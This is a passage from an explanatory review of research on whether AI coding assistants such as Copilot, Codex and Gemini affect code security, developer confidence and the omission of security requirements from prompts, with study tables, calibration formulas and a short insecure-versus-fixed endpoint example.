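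The researchers also had the Codex models write the whole program on their own, retrying until each function compiled. In five such programs by code-cushman-001, they counted 2.02 severe weaknesses per function, about the same as in the code written by people. In the simple model of acceptance, f and h were therefore nearly equal, so the assistant could do little harm even if the participants caught none of its flaws.

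Judging by the editor's logs, participants often accepted flawed suggestions. The researchers traced 564 flaws in the assisted group's code and attributed 63% to people and 36% to accepted suggestions. A little under half of the flaws from suggestions came from text accepted word for word, and the rest from suggestions that participants had edited. People wrote 60% of the lines and suggestions supplied 34%, so both sources had about the same number of flaws per line.

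The two sources are hard to separate completely. One common mistake was to store the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the name itself. If the program later frees that memory, the list points to space that may hold something else, a flaw known as use after free. Twenty-four assisted participants had this flaw in their final code, and for 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion. One of the 17 never accepted a flawed suggestion but still ended up with the flaw in two places. Once the flaw was in a participant's file, the model also tended to repeat it in its suggestions. One participant received 69 suggestions containing it, accepted five and finished with four copies.

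### An easier and a harder problem

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, also used C, but each of their 25 participants solved one problem with Copilot and another without it, with an hour for each. The researchers varied which problem came first and which one a participant solved with Copilot. Nineteen participants were graduate students, four were undergraduates and two were professionals, and most had never used Copilot.

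The two problems were a sign-in function and a function that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file. Two graders checked every solution against a list of possible CWEs, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transactions. The security score was the percentage of those weaknesses that the solution avoided.

| Problem | Median with Copilot | Median without | Mean with Copilot | Mean without | p |
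|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (easier) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 0.44 |
| Transactions (harder) | 54.2 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 0.36 |

The median score on the harder problem was 12.5 points higher with Copilot, or one and a half fewer weaknesses out of 12. The researchers scored only working solutions, and their flaw counts imply that they compared ten people with Copilot to eight without. By a rough calculation, the true difference in means could be anything from 11 points worse with Copilot to 25 points better. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* nevertheless lists the experiment as finding improved security on complex tasks.

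Asare and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the pattern, if it is real. People who struggle with a problem may stop caring about security and settle for anything that works, while Copilot's suggestions do not get worse when the user is under pressure. Participants did edit a smaller share of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem (17%, compared with 22% on the easier one). By the same reasoning, Copilot could reduce security for people who would otherwise have put it first, but the experiment could not test this.

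Solutions to the transactions problem could also be vulnerable to path traversal, as in the Stanford study's directory task. Four of the ten solutions written with Copilot had this flaw, compared with seven of the eight written without Copilot. This is the opposite of the Stanford result, but it is weak evidence because it is one comparison picked out of 12.

### Why the trials disagree

Two trials from 2026 tested newer models on larger or more professional groups. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared people using free or paid versions of Google's Gemini with people using no AI. The other trial, on Java security libraries, used Copilot with GPT-4o. The table lists both alongside the three earlier trials.

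| Trial | People | Assistant | Language | Security result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex, in a query panel | Python, JavaScript, C | odds of a secure answer roughly halved (p = 0.056) |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | Codex, as completions | C | more than 10% harm ruled out for compiling code (p = 0.04), not for code passing tests (p = 0.06) |
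| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot, as completions | C | no significant difference |
| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | 44 professionals | Copilot, completions and chat | Java | no fully secure answer with or without it |
| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly professionals | Gemini, free or paid | Python | mean score of 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 free, 2.26 paid; not significant |

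The wider literature is just as divided. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, attribute part of the disagreement to differences in study design. The five trials differ in too many ways for any single comparison to isolate a cause, but some explanations fit the results much better than others.

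### Language, model and interface

The programming language seems to explain much of the difference in results, although the models were not safer in C. The Stanford participants did worse with the assistant in Python and JavaScript but not clearly in C, and the two trials run entirely in C found no significant harm. However, according to *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), about 50% of the C programs in the 2021 Copilot study were vulnerable, compared with about 39% of the Python programs.

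The more likely reason is that people also write insecure C, which raises h along with f. Sandoval warns that memory errors made by almost everyone can hide a difference between the groups, and that the result could reverse for web code. The Gemini trial has since tested web code, and its participants did no worse with the assistant. The language may therefore help explain the early results, but using an assistant does not always reduce security in Python and web programming.

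Model strength does not explain why the early trials disagree, because Perry and colleagues, who found a loss of security, used a stronger Codex model than Sandoval and colleagues, who found little. It may still explain why newer trials find no harm. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure Copilot suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Of the five trials, only the one by Jost and colleagues randomly assigned people to different models, and the difference between free and paid Gemini was not significant. All five used models well behind today's, and none had participants hand the work to an agent.

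A completion tool also leaves more of the work to the developer than a query panel does. A panel can return a whole function, while Sandoval's assistant suggested a few lines at a time and participants wrote most of the program themselves. That could make people engage more with the code. However, Asare's participants accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions, so they don't seem to have been very selective, and the Gemini users prompted their assistant for code with no measurable loss of security. None of the trials compared completion with chat on the same model, so the interface could still matter.

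### Instructions and reference material

Participants in all five trials had some reason to think about security. Stanford's researchers introduced the problems as security-related, and Asare and colleagues explicitly told participants to write secure code. Sandoval and colleagues mentioned security only during recruitment, as one of several things they might measure. If such instructions protected people from an assistant's mistakes, the assistant should have done more harm in Sandoval's trial than in Stanford's, but it did not.

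Developers who are told to write secure code may not pass that instruction on to the model, and when they do, its effect varies. In *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025), a single sentence telling the model that it was a security-aware developer cut vulnerable code by 56% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-4o-mini, but did not help the older GPT-3.5-turbo. When Blain and Noiseux told models to follow security best practices, the average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Their prompts were weighted towards memory errors, which occurred almost as often with the instruction as without it.

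A more promising explanation is that web searches, which all five trials allowed, helped the control groups more on some tasks than on others. Stanford's controls could read library documentation that warned against insecure choices. A student searching for help with a linked list in C may find examples that use `sprintf` without mentioning its risks. Jost and colleagues cite an experiment by Acar and colleagues in which Android developers who used the forum Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. An assistant could therefore reduce security when it replaces good documentation but not when it replaces bad examples. This would explain the difference between the Stanford and New York results, but none of the trials tested it by varying the reference material.

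The control group may also have used AI tools. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people from theirs for doing so against instructions. Sandoval's control participants worked on their own computers for two weeks, so the researchers could keep other AI tools out of the study's editor but couldn't stop participants from using them elsewhere on those computers. Axelsson warns that when people don't follow the protocol, real differences between groups shrink, and a treatment can pass a non-inferiority test it should have failed.

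### How the researchers scored security

Changing the scoring method can reverse the direction of a small difference, as it does in Sandoval's per-line and per-function figures. It can also hide a difference. Nobody in the Java trial wrote a fully secure answer, so both conditions would score zero under all-or-nothing grading, even if one had fewer flaws. Counting flaws avoids this, but a missing check that rarely matters may count as much as a flaw that exposes every password.

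The trials also differed in how they treated broken code. Egli and Balebako recommend that code should pass functional tests before anyone assesses its security, because otherwise an empty function would count as secure. This rule introduces the bias described above, because an assistant changes whose code passes. In the Gemini trial, each group had 53 people after the researchers excluded those who broke the rules on AI use. Of these, 47 without AI, 41 with free Gemini and 50 with paid Gemini produced working solutions, and the published scores cover only them.

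A fairer analysis would include every participant and report the share whose code both worked and was secure. This would credit the assistant for helping more participants write working code, without hiding security flaws.

### Sample size

Chance could account for much of the disagreement among the early trials. The Stanford trial's confidence interval extends just far enough to include no effect, Sandoval's includes a modest rise in severe flaws, and Asare's includes both substantial harm and benefit. With intervals like these, three trials can easily reach different conclusions even if the assistants had similar effects.

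Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap between the Stanford and Gemini trials. After adjusting for experience and other factors, Jost and colleagues estimated that free Gemini multiplied the odds of passing a security check by 1.31, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.93. This barely overlaps with Stanford's interval, which ended at 1.02. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the assistants had the same effect on the odds in both settings. The tasks, participants and scoring all differed, so the newer model may not fully explain the gap, but the Stanford estimate is a poor predictor of the Gemini result.

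Larger trials are feasible. Borg (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, that tested whether AI-assisted Java code is harder for others to change later. The experiment found no significant difference, but it did not measure security.

A security trial would have to be even larger to rule out small harms. Based on the spread in Sandoval's results for code that passed the tests, a trial of the same design would need about 1,500 participants to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% increase in severe flaws per line, assuming the assistant made no difference. The five trials in the table had 333 participants in total.

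## Measuring whether confidence matches security

The Stanford ratings suggest that an assistant can cause overconfidence, but an agreement scale cannot establish it. The trial with 44 Java developers comes closer to establishing it because none of them happened to write a fully secure solution, so everyone who believed they had was wrong.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separated three errors that psychologists had been studying under one name. Overestimation means thinking one did better than one did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high against other people. Overprecision means being too sure of a judgment. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% certain contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain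 the right answer less than half the time.

The first two errors have simple formulas. Let Eᵢ be the score that person i expects to have earned and xᵢ the score they really earned, and let Eⱼ and xⱼ be the score that i expects of another person, j, and j's real score. Then

overestimation = Eᵢ − xᵢ

overplacement = (Eᵢ − Eⱼ) − (xᵢ − xⱼ).

Suppose a developer writes ten functions and believes four are secure, when only two are. She also believes that a colleague wrote six secure functions, when he wrote three. She overestimates herself by two functions, but her overplacement is (4 − 6) − (2 − 3) = −1, so she places herself too low relative to him.

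This combination is normal on hard tasks. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants a series of ten-question quizzes. On the hard quizzes, participants averaged 0.71 correct answers and believed they had 1.50, yet they tended to rank themselves too low against others. On the easy ones they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64. The proposed explanation is that people have only a rough impression of how they did, so they mix it with what they expected beforehand:

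estimate = w × expectation + (1 − w) × impression,

where w is between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression gets less reliable. A developer who expected five secure functions out of ten, has the impression that she managed one, and gives her expectation a weight of 0.4 will estimate 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If the impression was right, she overestimates by 1.6 without any vanity. Developers should therefore overestimate their security whenever secure code is harder to write than they expected, with or without an AI assistant.

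For acceptance, overestimation matters more than overplacement, because it weakens a developer's reason to search a suggestion for flaws.

### From agreement to probability

In both the Stanford and the Java trial, participants used a five-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that they had solved the task securely. A rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, since one developer may choose it when she is 60% sure and another only when he is 95% sure. If half the answers rated 4 turn out to be secure, she was slightly overconfident and he was badly overconfident, even though they gave the same rating. Random assignment should roughly balance these differences between groups, so a higher average suggests that one group is more confident than the other, but it can't show that either group is too confident.

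The wording causes a separate problem, because someone whose program does not run has good reason to disagree that they "solved" the task securely, even if they never thought about security.

Researchers could ask for a probability instead and pay people for accuracy. Moore and Healy had participants give a probability to every possible quiz score and then paid them, in dollars,

1 + 2q − Σp²,

where q is the probability they had given to the score they actually got and Σp² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they gave. Someone who was certain and right earned $2, and someone who was certain and wrong earned nothing.

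The same rule works with two outcomes, secure and insecure. A developer who is 70% sure that her code is secure maximizes her expected payment by reporting 70%. She can expect $1.58 for that report, compared with $1.50 if she reports 50% and $1.40 if she claims to be certain.

A probability for a single answer still mixes overestimation with overprecision. A developer who is 95% sure that an insecure function is secure has both overestimated her work and been too sure of her judgment. Moore and Healy avoid this by asking about a set of questions. In a security trial, researchers could ask how many of, say, twelve specific checks the code would pass. A developer who was far too sure that her code would pass exactly five, when it passed eight, would show overprecision combined with underestimation.

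### The change in confidence minus the change in security

Let C₁ be the average probability that people with an assistant give to their code being secure, and S₁ the share of their code that is secure. Let C₀ and S₀ be the same figures for the control group. Each group overestimates its security by C − S, so the overconfidence that the assistant adds is (C₁ − S₁) − (C₀ − S₀), or equivalently

D = (C₁ − C₀) − (S₁ − S₀).

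This is the change in confidence minus the change in security. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the assistant does | Confidence, control → assisted | Secure code, control → assisted | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence, lowers security | 60% → 75% | 40% → 30% | +25 points |
| Raises both equally | 60% → 75% | 40% → 55% | 0 |
| Lowers security only | 60% → 60% | 40% → 30% | +10 points |
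| Changes neither | 70% → 70% | 10% → 10% | 0 |

In the second row, people with the assistant are more confident, but their code is correspondingly more secure, so a rise in confidence alone does not show that an assistant causes overconfidence. In the third row, the assistant increases overconfidence because developers write less secure code with it but are as confident as before. In the last row, developers are overconfident by 60 points with or without the assistant, so the assistant is not the cause.

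The Stanford results point toward the first row, but they don't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate D from them. Measuring D well would take a large trial. By a rough calculation, if stated probabilities typically differ from their average by 25 points, a trial would need about 500 people per group, each doing one task, to detect a D of 10 points four times out of five.

### Knowing which answers are insecure

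D is an average over many answers, but a developer accepts or rejects one suggestion at a time, so it also helps to know which pieces of code are doubtful.

Calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, goes some way towards this. Perfect calibration means that of all the answers to which people give a 70% chance of being secure, 70% are. To measure how far a developer falls short, a researcher sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence. If group k has nₖ answers with an average confidence of cₖ, and a share sₖ of them is secure, then

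calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |cₖ − sₖ|.

Discrimination is a developer's ability to tell their secure answers from their insecure ones. A simple measure is their average confidence in the secure answers minus their average confidence in the insecure ones.

In a hypothetical example, two developers, Mia and Tom, each write ten functions, four of which are secure. Mia estimates a 40% chance that each of her functions is secure. Tom estimates a 90% chance for each of his four secure functions and 60% for each of the other six.

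| | Overestimation | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Tom | 32 points | 40 points | 30 points |

Mia is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which functions to check. If each of them has time to check six, Tom will pick exactly the six insecure ones, while Mia can do no better than pick at random. Tom's overconfidence does harm if he uses a fixed threshold for accepting code. If he accepts every function he considers more likely secure than not, he accepts all ten, including the six insecure ones.

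An assistant could therefore affect security by making developers more confident in all their code or by making their doubts a less accurate guide to which code is insecure. A trial that reports only average confidence can miss the second effect.

### Two Java tasks, with and without Copilot

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi and colleagues recruited professional Java developers through the marketplace Freelancer. Of 207 applicants, 49 completed the tasks. The researchers excluded five, some for apparently using AI where it was not allowed, and analysed the other 44.

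Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without AI. The researchers varied the order and which task was done with Copilot across four groups of 11, so 22 people did each task in each condition. They told everyone they would assess both correctness and security.

The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server using JSSE, Java's standard library for such connections. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and a program should check that the certificate is valid and belongs to the intended server. Without the second check, an attacker with a valid certificate for another site can pose as the server and read the traffic.

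The harder task was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account. The program uses OAuth, which gives it access to the account without the user's password. The user approves the request on Google's page, Google sends back a short code, and the program exchanges this code for a token that gives access to the mailbox. When it exchanges the code, a secure program also proves that it made the request. Otherwise, another program that intercepts the code may be able to use it.

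Two graders independently checked every solution that worked or needed only minor changes. The number of people in each row of the table is out of 22, and the ratings come from the published percentages.

| | Connection, no AI | Connection, Copilot | Gmail, no AI | Gmail, Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 22 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Average time | 26 min | 14 min | 62 min | 23 min |
| Fully secure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
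| Agreed they had solved it securely | 17 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Neutral | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Disagreed | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Copilot raised the share of fully working solutions to the Gmail task from 45% to 91% (p = 0.007 after adjusting for the developers' backgrounds), but it made almost no difference to security. On the connection task, 19 people without Copilot and 18 with it allowed outdated encryption standards or did not specify a version. Two people without Copilot and one with it wrote code that accepts any certificate, and nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the right server. On the Gmail task, nobody included the proof that protects the intercepted code, and two people, both without Copilot, sent data over an unencrypted connection.

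### What the ratings show when every answer is insecure

When neither condition produces any secure answers, S₁ and S₀ are both zero and the formula reduces to D = C₁ − C₀. Any increase in confidence is then an equal increase in overconfidence, whether or not Copilot changed the code.

Across the two tasks, 31 of 44 ratings were positive in each condition, with and without Copilot. Copilot users rated their code insecure less often (three ratings against eight) and gave neutral ratings more often (ten against five). Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on the ratings.

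The results also differed between the two tasks. On the Gmail task, more people agreed that they had solved the task securely when they had Copilot, and the average rating rose from about 3.5 to about 4. But 12 of the 22 people without Copilot had not produced a fully working program, so some of them may have disagreed because they hadn't solved the task at all. On the connection task, everyone's program worked, so the comparison is cleaner. The average rating was just under 4 in both conditions, and fewer people with Copilot than without it agreed that their solution was secure. Perhaps some of the people with Copilot were unsure about code they had not written.

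The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Copilot has no effect, because the trial was too small to detect one. On the connection task, three of the 22 people without Copilot admitted that their code was insecure. Even if nobody with Copilot had admitted it, a standard exact test would have given p = 0.23. Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Write, Read, or Fix?*, cite an analysis which found that many trials with developers were also too small to detect even large effects.

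Because all the answers were insecure, they also can't be used to measure discrimination, meaning how well the developers could tell secure answers from insecure ones. The developers could not have been underconfident either, since no one can believe that a completely insecure set of answers is less secure than it is.

The all-or-nothing grade also affects how overconfident the developers look, because a developer may have had a less demanding standard in mind when agreeing with the statement. Counting flaws gives an average of 1.95 out of three on the connection task without Copilot and 1.86 with it. If the researchers had asked participants to guess their own count, they could have measured overestimation on a scale where people differed.

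### Overconfidence before AI assistants

Developers misjudged the security of their own code before they had AI assistants. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 256 Python developers recruited from GitHub. Each used one of five encryption libraries for tasks such as storing a key or encrypting a text. The researchers asked them to imagine writing an app for volunteers who collect sensitive evidence in dangerous places and whose devices might be seized and hacked, so participants had good reason to think about security.

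Afterwards, the researchers showed participants their own code and asked whether it was secure, again on a five-point scale. In 78 of 396 working solutions (19.7%), the developer agreed that the code was secure but the graders found it insecure.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the 70% of positive ratings in the Java trial because the two have different denominators. The 19.7% is a share of all working solutions, including the secure ones, whereas every solution that the graders assessed in the Java trial was insecure. If half of the 396 solutions had been insecure, the developers would have been wrong about 39% of those. On the hardest task, checking a certificate, no working solution was secure, just as in the Java trial nine years later.

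Acar and colleagues found no factor that significantly predicted the mistaken belief. The choice of library did not predict it, and people with a security background were, if anything, more likely to hold it (odds ratio 1.65, interval 0.86 to 3.14).

Pasting code roughly tripled the odds that a solution worked, but the best-fitting models of security and of mistaken belief did not include pasting as a factor. In the Java trial, Copilot similarly led to far more working programs, with no clear change in their security or in the developers' opinion of it. This is only a loose comparison because participants chose for themselves whether to paste, but working, insecure code from other sources was already a familiar problem before AI models began generating code.

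### How developers judged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) offers a parallel about self-assessment, though the trial measured speed rather than security. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 developers who did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

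The developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

Here belief and outcome are in the same units, so the error is easy to calculate. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by 39 percentage points. They believed AI had sped them up, even though the measured slowdown comes from the times they had recorded themselves for each task. Developers have less information about security, because a silent flaw leaves no record.

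The trial also separates overall bias from discrimination, which here means the ability to tell long tasks from short ones. The developers discriminated fairly well, as their forecasts correlated with the real times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, but they were wrong about whether the tool helped. A developer might likewise know which of her functions is the riskiest and still be wrong about how an assistant affects the security of her code.

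The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original developers were about 18% faster with newer tools, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. That figure is unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld from the study the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier mistake. The survey did not measure how long tasks took, so some of the reported speedup may be real.

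### How much of the overconfidence the assistant adds

The Stanford ratings suggest that assistants create false confidence, as does the finding that fewer Copilot users admitted that their Java code was insecure. The speed trial makes this more plausible, since developers in it overestimated how much the tool helped them. Other evidence suggests that developers are overconfident even without assistants. Acar and colleagues found mistaken beliefs among developers before AI assistants existed, and professionals in the Java trial were just as likely to call insecure code secure when they had written it alone. Psychologists also find overconfidence on hard tasks in general.

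For professionals on hard security tasks, the second explanation has better support. Much of the overconfidence was there without the assistant, and the Java trial shows no clear sign that Copilot added more. But such a small trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it does not refute the Stanford result. The Stanford controls may have been unusually modest. The few with insecure encryption code averaged 2.0, while the Java developers averaged between 3.5 and 4 without Copilot. Students who know they are weak at security may have more room to gain false confidence than professionals who already think they are good at it.

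Neither trial used a current assistant. A model that writes more secure code raises S₁. If developers do not notice the improvement, D becomes negative, meaning the assistant makes them less overconfident than they would be alone.

Whatever Copilot did to anyone's confidence, it doubled the number of working but insecure Gmail programs, from ten to 20.

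## Security requirements that developers leave out of their requests

Developers who worry about security often don't ask for it. An AI assistant can then return insecure code that does everything the developer described, so the developer has no reason to check it more closely. The gap between knowing about a risk and asking for protection from it existed before AI assistants. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on storing passwords, in which developers received the requests instead of writing them.

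### Passwords stored as plain text

A website should not store passwords in plain text, because anyone who steals the database could then log in as any user. It should run each password through a hash function, which produces a string that is impractical to turn back into the password, and store only that string. A good implementation also adds a random value, called a salt, to each password so that identical passwords produce different strings, and uses a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt to hinder attackers who guess passwords in bulk. A site that does none of this works just as well for its users, so normal use doesn't reveal the flaw.

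In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a working day to write the registration feature of a social network in Java. They told half the students to store passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy programming interfaces are to use, without mentioning security. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina and colleagues, 2018) expanded the experiment to 40 students, including 18 from the first study.

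Students might neglect security because they know nobody will use their code. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues therefore hired 43 freelancers for a similar job, posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. One freelancer suspected the job was part of a study, so the researchers left that person out of the comparison.

The researchers scored each solution out of seven, and a score of six meant good industry practice. The table shows how many people used any hash function and how many scored at least six. For the freelancers, it counts only the first version they handed in.

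| Participants | Hashed, instructed | Hashed, uninstructed | Six points, instructed | Six points, uninstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students (2017) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 40 students (2018) | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 42 freelancers (2019) | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

The instruction made a large difference in every study, although the groups were too small to measure it precisely. Among the freelancers, it multiplied the odds of hashing by about 6.5, with an interval from 1.4 to 37. Without an instruction, the freelancers did somewhat better than the students, but most of them also stored plain text or something easily reversed, even though nearly all believed they were working for a real client.

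Students also overestimated how likely they were to store passwords securely without being told to. In the 2018 study, 14 instructed students believed they had stored the passwords securely, and nine of them said they would have done so without the instruction. Only two of the 20 uninstructed students tried to store them securely.

### Fourteen professionals and an AI agent

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap among professionals who work with AI. They interviewed 15 software developers, most with one to four years' experience, about how they handle security and how far they trust AI-written code. Most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Immediately after the interviews, 14 of the developers did a coding task with Gemini CLI, a terminal-based agent, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They thought aloud while the researchers watched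 their screens.

Participants chose from three tasks: adding a feature that updates a user's profile, setting up a new server project, or fixing an upload function that sometimes put files in the wrong user's folder. The instructions did not mention security, although those for the profile task invited participants to add any checks they considered appropriate.

None of the 14 participants asked for security in their first prompt, not even those who had described the relevant risks in the interview minutes earlier. One passage of the paper gives the number who didn't ask as 12, but the abstract and several other passages give it as 14. The 12 may actually be the number who later failed to catch a flaw.

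Only two people noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One was working on the profile feature, for which the agent had written code that, in outline, does this:

```python
@app.post("/update-profile")
def update_profile():
    data = request.get_json()
    user = users[data["user_id"]]
    user["display_name"] = data["display_name"]
    user["bio"] = data["bio"]
    return {"status": "ok"}
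```

The function takes the user's number from the incoming message. Anyone who replaces their own number with 123 can rewrite the profile of user 123. A safe version takes the number from the server's record of who has logged in:

```python
    user = users[session["user_id"]]
```

The task description specified that the message would contain `user_id`, so the unsafe code follows the request exactly. The developer who caught the flaw noticed that the code never checked who sent the message.

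The other developer fixed the upload function and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent's answer covered denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server with traffic, and the developer admitted to not having considered them. The remaining 12 developers either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

### From writing to reviewing

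Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Developers who write a function by hand have to decide, line by line, where each piece of data comes from and whether to trust it. With an assistant, they describe what the function should do and then look for problems in the result. By then the code works and time is short, so the security check is easier to skip. The researchers call the security requirement missing from the request a "prompting gap" and attribute it more to the design of the tools than to developers' ignorance or carelessness.

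In the sessions, these developers left security out of their first prompts and rarely made up for it in review. Without a control group, the sessions can't show whether using an assistant changed how they handled security. The password studies give a reason to doubt that it did. Students who weren't told to consider security ignored it even when they wrote their own code or copied it from websites, so the careful coding that assistants are supposed to have displaced may never have been common.

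Participants gave differing accounts of how AI affected their work. One said it had made him lazy and that he no longer read code line by line. Another said he worked as he always had, and a third said the assistant sometimes suggested something he had not considered.

The setting may also have exaggerated the problem. Participants had no real users to protect, and one who was satisfied with the result said he would not have been satisfied with it at work. They may also have treated the task description as a complete specification. Developers can also address security after the first prompt, as the one who caught the profile flaw did. On the other hand, the interview had just drawn participants' attention to security, which should have made them more likely than usual to mention it.

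Bappy and colleagues also conclude that experience did not reliably predict who caught flaws, but only two of the 14 participants succeeded, too few to show much of a pattern. Neither was among the four who had started their careers with AI tools, which would happen by chance about half the time. The groups are also unreliable, because the one for people who started work before 2022 includes two developers with two years' experience, although the study began in late 2025.

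### Habits that developers invented for themselves

Several participants had their own ways of controlling AI. One had revoked his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he did not want. Another reviewed every proposed change separately and stopped the agent if it started running scripts he had not asked for. Before starting the task, a third wrote a configuration file with rules for code style and error handling. A fourth began his requests with a template describing the application's structure and tests. Others avoided giving the assistant passwords, keys or client details.

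Bappy and colleagues describe these strategies as effective where developers used them, but there is little evidence for this. In the sessions, only the question about remaining security concerns clearly turned up a problem the developer had missed. Many of the other habits address different risks. Restricting an agent's permissions protects the developer's files and computer, but it doesn't make a function that lets strangers edit profiles any safer. Rules about code style don't supply a missing security requirement either.

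### How practitioners describe their checks

Earlier interviews suggest that professionals knew about the problem but mostly checked for other things. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 professionals between July 2023 and March 2024. They were more experienced than Bappy's participants, averaging 14.6 years in the industry, and all dealt with security at least sometimes.

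Most of the developers said they distrusted AI-written code and usually read it, ran it, and fixed whatever failed. About half also described having a colleague review it before it was added to the shared codebase, and many used tests or scanners. Some looked for security problems while reading, but most were more concerned with whether the code worked, and one did not check security at all. Much of the protection against flaws that caused no visible failure therefore depended on this reading and on later reviewers.

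Some of these professionals had noticed that ChatGPT omits protections unless someone requests them. One said, "If you don't ask it, it doesn't include the security steps in the code." Another gave password hashing as an example. Others considered the risk small because they used AI only for short functions, though the path check in the Stanford experiment was also a short function.

Klemmer and colleagues warn that their participants may have overstated how carefully they check code. Bappy and colleagues' sessions support this, as developers who described careful review in the interview did not always carry it over into their prompts. Klemmer and colleagues also analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments about AI-assisted programming, only two of which were specifically about security.

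The same omission appears on a larger scale in real projects. Developers who use agents often keep a file of standing instructions in the project, which the agent reads before every task, so they could conveniently state security requirements there once. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 of these files and found that 75.9% covered testing but only 14.8% covered security. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a separate study of 12,110 files for the Cursor editor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. The two security figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of files and the second is a share of instructions. Some of these projects may have little need for security rules, or may keep them elsewhere.

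Developers seldom raise security in conversation either, as the Stanford experiment found. In the Java trial reported in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, only seven participants mentioned security in their prompts, although the researchers had said they would assess it. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) covers real conversations with ChatGPT. A scanner flagged code in 1,214 of the English-language conversations, but only six of the users' follow-up messages in those conversations were about secure coding. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) identified 102 ChatGPT conversations in which security came up, and in 69 of them it first came up in the model's answer.

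### Missing knowledge or a missing trigger

A developer may leave out a security requirement because they don't know the risk or the remedy, or because they know both but nothing in the task reminds them. Training should help with the first problem. It may do little by itself for the second, where a reminder at the right moment could do more.

Records of prompts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a prompt without a security requirement looks the same either way. Interviews are more informative. In the 2017 password study, all five uninstructed students who used Spring, a framework with built-in password protection, stored the passwords as plain text but could later explain hashing in some depth. In a pilot for that study, some uninstructed participants also knew enough to add password security, and went back to their code to do so after reaching a final questionnaire with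 questions about it.

When Naiakshina and colleagues asked the 20 uninstructed students in the larger study to explain themselves, eight said they did not know that hashing and salting mattered, three said they had put working code first, and two said that security was not part of the task. Such answers are unreliable because people may claim knowledge to avoid embarrassment or claim ignorance to avoid explaining a choice.

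The best evidence comes from comparing the same 18 freelancers before and after a request for secure storage. All of them had submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. The researchers pointed this out and added, "Could you also store it securely?" Twelve then used a hash function, typically within a few hours. They could have done so from the start, either from memory or by looking it up.

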